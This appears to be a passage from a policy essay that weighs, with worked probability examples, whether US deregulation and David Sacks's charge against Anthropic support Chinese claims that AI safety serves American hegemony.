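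The new administration then revoked Biden's executive order, refused to sign the Paris declaration and removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus student prize essay, reports that the international network of such institutes had also dropped the word by December 2025. The break was incomplete because Biden's memorandum stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026. But Sacks's attack on safety laws was part of the change, so it is better evidence against the claim about Washington than for the claim about the labs, which it supports only weakly.

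Lu and Cai, writing in 2025, do treat safety testing as a source of power, but they associate it with Britain, which they say uses safety evaluations to gain discourse power over technology. They also say the European Union hopes to set the global agenda with its AI Act. They found minimal regulation in the United States that year, even though they believe that rules bring power and accuse Washington of seeking hegemony.

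### The case that the accusation strengthened the reading

Before 2025, readers in third countries could discount a Chinese writer's complaint that American safety talk was self-serving, because the writer had an obvious interest in making it. A similar charge is harder to discount when it comes from the White House's own AI adviser, who dealt with the AI companies and had no wish to help Beijing. People rightly give extra weight to an admission that hurts the speaker's own side. After October 2025, an American diplomat who proposed a testing standard abroad could expect to hear that a senior American official had called such proposals a business strategy.

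Sacks accused a domestic opponent of bad faith, and the accusation helped his own campaign against state AI laws. An admission would have been more persuasive evidence that AI safety serves US hegemony, but it would have had to come from Anthropic, or from an official who said that Washington had promoted safety rules to hold China back.

An example with invented numbers shows how much Sacks's word should have moved a neutral reader. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that Anthropic seeks safety rules largely to burden its competitors. Sacks opposed the laws, disliked the company's politics and came from venture capital, so he might well have made the charge even if it were false. Suppose he would make it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. In 100 such cases, 50 true and 50 false, he would make the charge in 40 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones.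 The charge is true in 40 of those 70 cases, so hearing it should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 57%.

| Reader's belief before | Chance of the charge if true | Chance of the charge if false | Reader's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

The last row describes an accuser with no stake, who would seldom make such a charge without good grounds. A reader who thinks better of Sacks than these figures imply could put the chance of a false charge at 0.3, which would bring their estimate to 73%. Documents would have been stronger evidence than his reputation, good or bad, but he offered very few.

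Other critics who made the charge add some evidence. If Sacks, Sam Altman and Yann LeCun had each made it independently, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the three together would raise a probability of 50% to about 70%. The actual increase should be smaller, because the charge was circulating widely among people who follow one another's statements, and Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor.

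All of this concerns only the labs. Suppose the same reader had thought it 60% likely that Washington was promoting the labs' rules abroad, and lowered that to 20% after the events of 2025. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true falls from 30% to about 11%, even though the reader now believes Sacks a little more. The hegemony reading could still be right for some other reason, but this argument for it would be much weaker.

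Most of the American critics think that safety advocacy harms American dominance, which is another difficulty for anyone who quotes them to show that it serves US hegemony. A July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, accuses the company of pursuing "its own selfish interests at the expense of America's technological supremacy". Sriram Krishnan warned in 2025 that overregulation could cede the field to China. A Chinese critic may trust these people about Anthropic's motives and still think they are wrong about the strategic effects, since someone can know a company well and misjudge world politics. But the critic then needs separate evidence that safety rules help the United States, which the American accusation does not provide.

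### The case that it complicated the reading

Vance announced that he had not come to Paris to talk about AI safety. Anyone who believed that AI safety was merely an American instrument should have been pleased, but none of the Chinese responses to his speech welcomed it on those grounds. China Daily regretted that Washington was neglecting safety, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is a sham. China had just launched its own safety network, and in July its government published a plan that called for risk assessments and testing.

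China also had a practical reason to take up AI safety. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argued that American hostility to global AI governance was bound to increase China's influence in international organisations, although those organisations might come to matter less. The Chinese government could present itself as the defender of safety, but it would lose that advantage if its own newspapers called safety a pretext.

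The contradiction is less sharp than it looks because different people made the conflicting claims. The Foreign Ministry had never called safety a pretext, so it had no such claim to retract. The tension is mainly a problem for commentators who see rule-making as a weapon. They could answer that they support safety under the United Nations and object to safety on American terms. That position is consistent, but it concedes that the dangers are real and reduces the dispute to who should write the rules.

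Defending safety in public also does not show that the Chinese leadership worries about it much. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the safety network mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, the network does not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is more sceptical. It argues that China's leaders see AI above all as a way to raise the country's standing in the world, and that outsiders should measure Chinese promises against safety failures that remain unresolved. If that is right, China was using safety to gain influence too. The idea that safety rules bring power could still be true, but there would be no reason to apply it only to the United States.

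### The case that it changed little

When Trump replaced Biden, Washington reversed its position on safety but kept restricting chips. If safety rules had been the main Chinese grievance, criticism should have softened in 2025. Instead, Lu and Cai describe a move from a "small yard with high walls" to a "large yard with deep walls". They count 3,163 entries on the American list of restricted organisations by late September 2025, and note a new rule extending the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a company on the list. Xiao opened an article that month by saying that Trump, like Biden, wanted to maintain America's technological leadership and win the global competition.

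Export controls on chips had also affected Chinese attitudes to AI safety when Washington was still enthusiastic about it. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published in May 2026, that American officials had pushed hard for talks on the subject. Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the controls. It changed its mind after it realised that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership, and that it had little to lose by talking.

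This seems the best account of the older scholarly criticism, but it separates chips from safety a little too sharply. Amodei argues for chip controls partly on safety grounds. Yao and Guo point out that his June 2026 policy essay combined rules for testing models with a plan for a coalition of democracies that would share AI supplies and tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. A critic could build a better argument from this than the one above: a safety lab asks for chip controls in the name of safety, Washington imposes them on China, and so a safety argument helps preserve American dominance.

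That version's claim about Washington was true in 2025 and is still true. But that version lacks evidence that the labs' arguments made much difference. The government has its own military reasons for the controls and would probably keep them even if Anthropic never mentioned them again. Sacks's charge doesn't support that version either, since it concerned American start-ups.

### Blaming the company instead of the government

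By August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian was applying the word "hegemony" to Anthropic itself. It asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity became synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony", and reported that 39% of the world's software developers, and 47% of those in the United States, were using Claude Code at work. Sacks's charge supports this version of the hegemony argument most. Washington's rejection of safety rules in 2025 doesn't undermine it, because a company can seek power whatever its government wants.

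But the conclusion is now about corporate power, which may harm Americans as much as anyone. By the commentary's own figures, American developers depend on Claude Code more than developers elsewhere do. The figures also have little to do with safety, since programmers presumably chose the tool because it works well. A critic of Anthropic's market power might even find allies in Washington, which would fit poorly with a theory of American hegemony.

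Scholars at Fudan University link Anthropic more closely to the US government. Their June 2026 paper on the company's proposed pause cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, where they were helping the agency use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. The scholars say this makes a call for a worldwide pause on safety grounds less persuasive. They warn that such corporate proposals may become tools in the competition between countries unless states enforce them.

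The report about the engineers is good evidence that a safety lab can serve American power directly. But the agency wanted a model that could break into computer systems, which no safety rule provided. The same paper records that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost government business because of limits it set in the name of safety, so it is a poor example of safety serving the state.

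### Replacing safety with security

A defender of the hegemony reading can also argue that Washington changed its pretext from safety to security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the week of the Paris summit, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the focus was narrowing, perhaps dangerously, from harm in general to attacks by enemies. When the American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that it was also to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

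Events in 2026 made this version more plausible. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced Biden's from 2024 and told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A week later the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the memorandum and the executive order on voluntary testing as a turn from deregulating industry toward security. The revision to the argument is hardly noticeable in Chinese because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a writer who accused Washington of exploiting *anquan* in 2023 could repeat the sentence unchanged in 2026.

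The drawback is that the argument no longer depends on Anthropic's warnings about loss of control or on Sacks's charge. It becomes the complaint about national security controls that Chinese officials have made for years. That complaint may well be justified, but it would be equally justified if all of Anthropic's warnings were sincere.

### Finding hegemony in deregulation

No Chinese scholar discussed here asks whether Sacks's accusation and Washington's deregulation together fit the view that AI safety serves US hegemony. Cai and Wang come closest, because their theory covers both regulation and its absence. They argue that Trump removes obstacles for AI companies when their technology adds to his power and restricts them when it threatens his power. This explains why an administration that scorned safety rules began to consider reviewing new models after Mythos appeared. It also explains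 the quarrel over Anthropic's limits on military use, where they say Trump cared more about the security of his power than about technical safety.

The Chinese commentators have good evidence that the US government pursued deregulation and dominance together. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) quotes the White House as saying in 2025 that it intended to "cement US dominance in artificial intelligence". Cai and Wang add later examples. In December 2025, American officials met privately in Tokyo with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain to discuss the challenge from Chinese AI standards. In February 2026, Washington proposed a "Tech Corps" that would send Americans to help developing countries use American chips and software.

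This revision accounts for most of the facts, but it also gives up the most of the original view. If the United States dominates by removing rules, then safety rules restrain American power. On this view, Sacks serves US hegemony and Amodei hinders it, at least when he asks for testing in the United States. A Chinese writer who holds this view and quotes Sacks against Anthropic is siding with the hegemon against one of its critics.

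The theory may also explain too much. If lifting rules and imposing them can both serve Trump's power, only a decision that reduced that power would count against the theory. The June order against Anthropic, issued after Cai and Wang wrote, may be such a decision, because it cut off foreign customers and they see exports as a main source of American influence. They could reply that Trump was asserting control over an unruly company. That is possible, but he would have been giving up influence abroad to gain control at home, and the theory provides no way to tell which he should prefer.

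### What outside analysts think changed Chinese views

Outside analysts of Chinese AI policy think American deregulation played a small part in how Chinese views of safety developed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said on ChinaTalk that the Chinese debate had changed considerably, "largely in response to the development of the technology". He also credited Chinese groups that had brought the issue to the leadership's attention. He compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of China's AI safety governance framework and found that misuse, loss of control and the effect on jobs were all more prominent in the later one. When he asked people involved about this in September 2025, they said safety was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

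The dates support him. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were already enthusiastic about founding a safety institute, Singer and colleagues report, and in September the scientist Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese safety research network. Both events came before Trump's election. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that one of China's seven top officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at the Davos forum in January 2025, weeks before Vance spoke.

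Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in catastrophic risk to a few scientists in the late 2010s, whose ideas gained standing through foreign meetings and joint statements. They regard this as a case of safety ideas spreading from one political system to another without a treaty. A critic might still call that American influence, since people can adopt a dominant country's ideas willingly, but these scientists continued to hold these ideas after Washington had lost interest.

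On these accounts, deregulation did affect diplomacy. Gewirtz said that Vance and others had mocked AI safety so openly that talks with China about it became "a non-starter", because the United States itself didn't want them. Singer and colleagues likewise list the administration's preference for opportunity over safety among the obstacles facing China's network. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) describes a related effect among developing countries, presenting Chinese training workshops as part of a bid for leadership there, in contrast to what China sees as American-led protectionism in technology. American policy thus left China with fewer people to talk to and a stronger appeal to developing countries, but neither effect means that Chinese experts changed their beliefs about the risks.

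China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that Chinese and Western ideas of safety have come closer. It calls the convergence "imagined" and criticises both Sheehan and Anthropic's Jack Clark for believing in it. Its example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Sheehan himself said that, in practice, Chinese companies' testing for the gravest risks was far below the American level, because they put their effort into complying with their government's many other rules. American companies, he said, had few rules and tested voluntarily. If safety were only a cover for American interests, it would be strange for American labs to test more when no law required it, but Yao and Guo would answer that Anthropic hopes to turn that early spending into an advantage.

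By May 2026 the positions of 2025 had partly reversed. Sheehan's impression, which he said did not come from inside information, was that Washington was now the side pressing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed that month to start government talks on AI. Xiao wrote in Foreign Policy that the two countries were beginning to agree at least that AI safety was important. Xiao's evidence was that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, had begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence. Tsinghua's centre posted the article in Chinese on 3 September.

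In another article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao asked Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance "through the framework of technological containment". The advice applies equally to Chinese commentators who see containment behind every safety proposal. Xiao criticized Amodei's motives in Global Times that September. That criticism is consistent with the advice, as long as nobody infers from Amodei's motives that Americans made up the danger.
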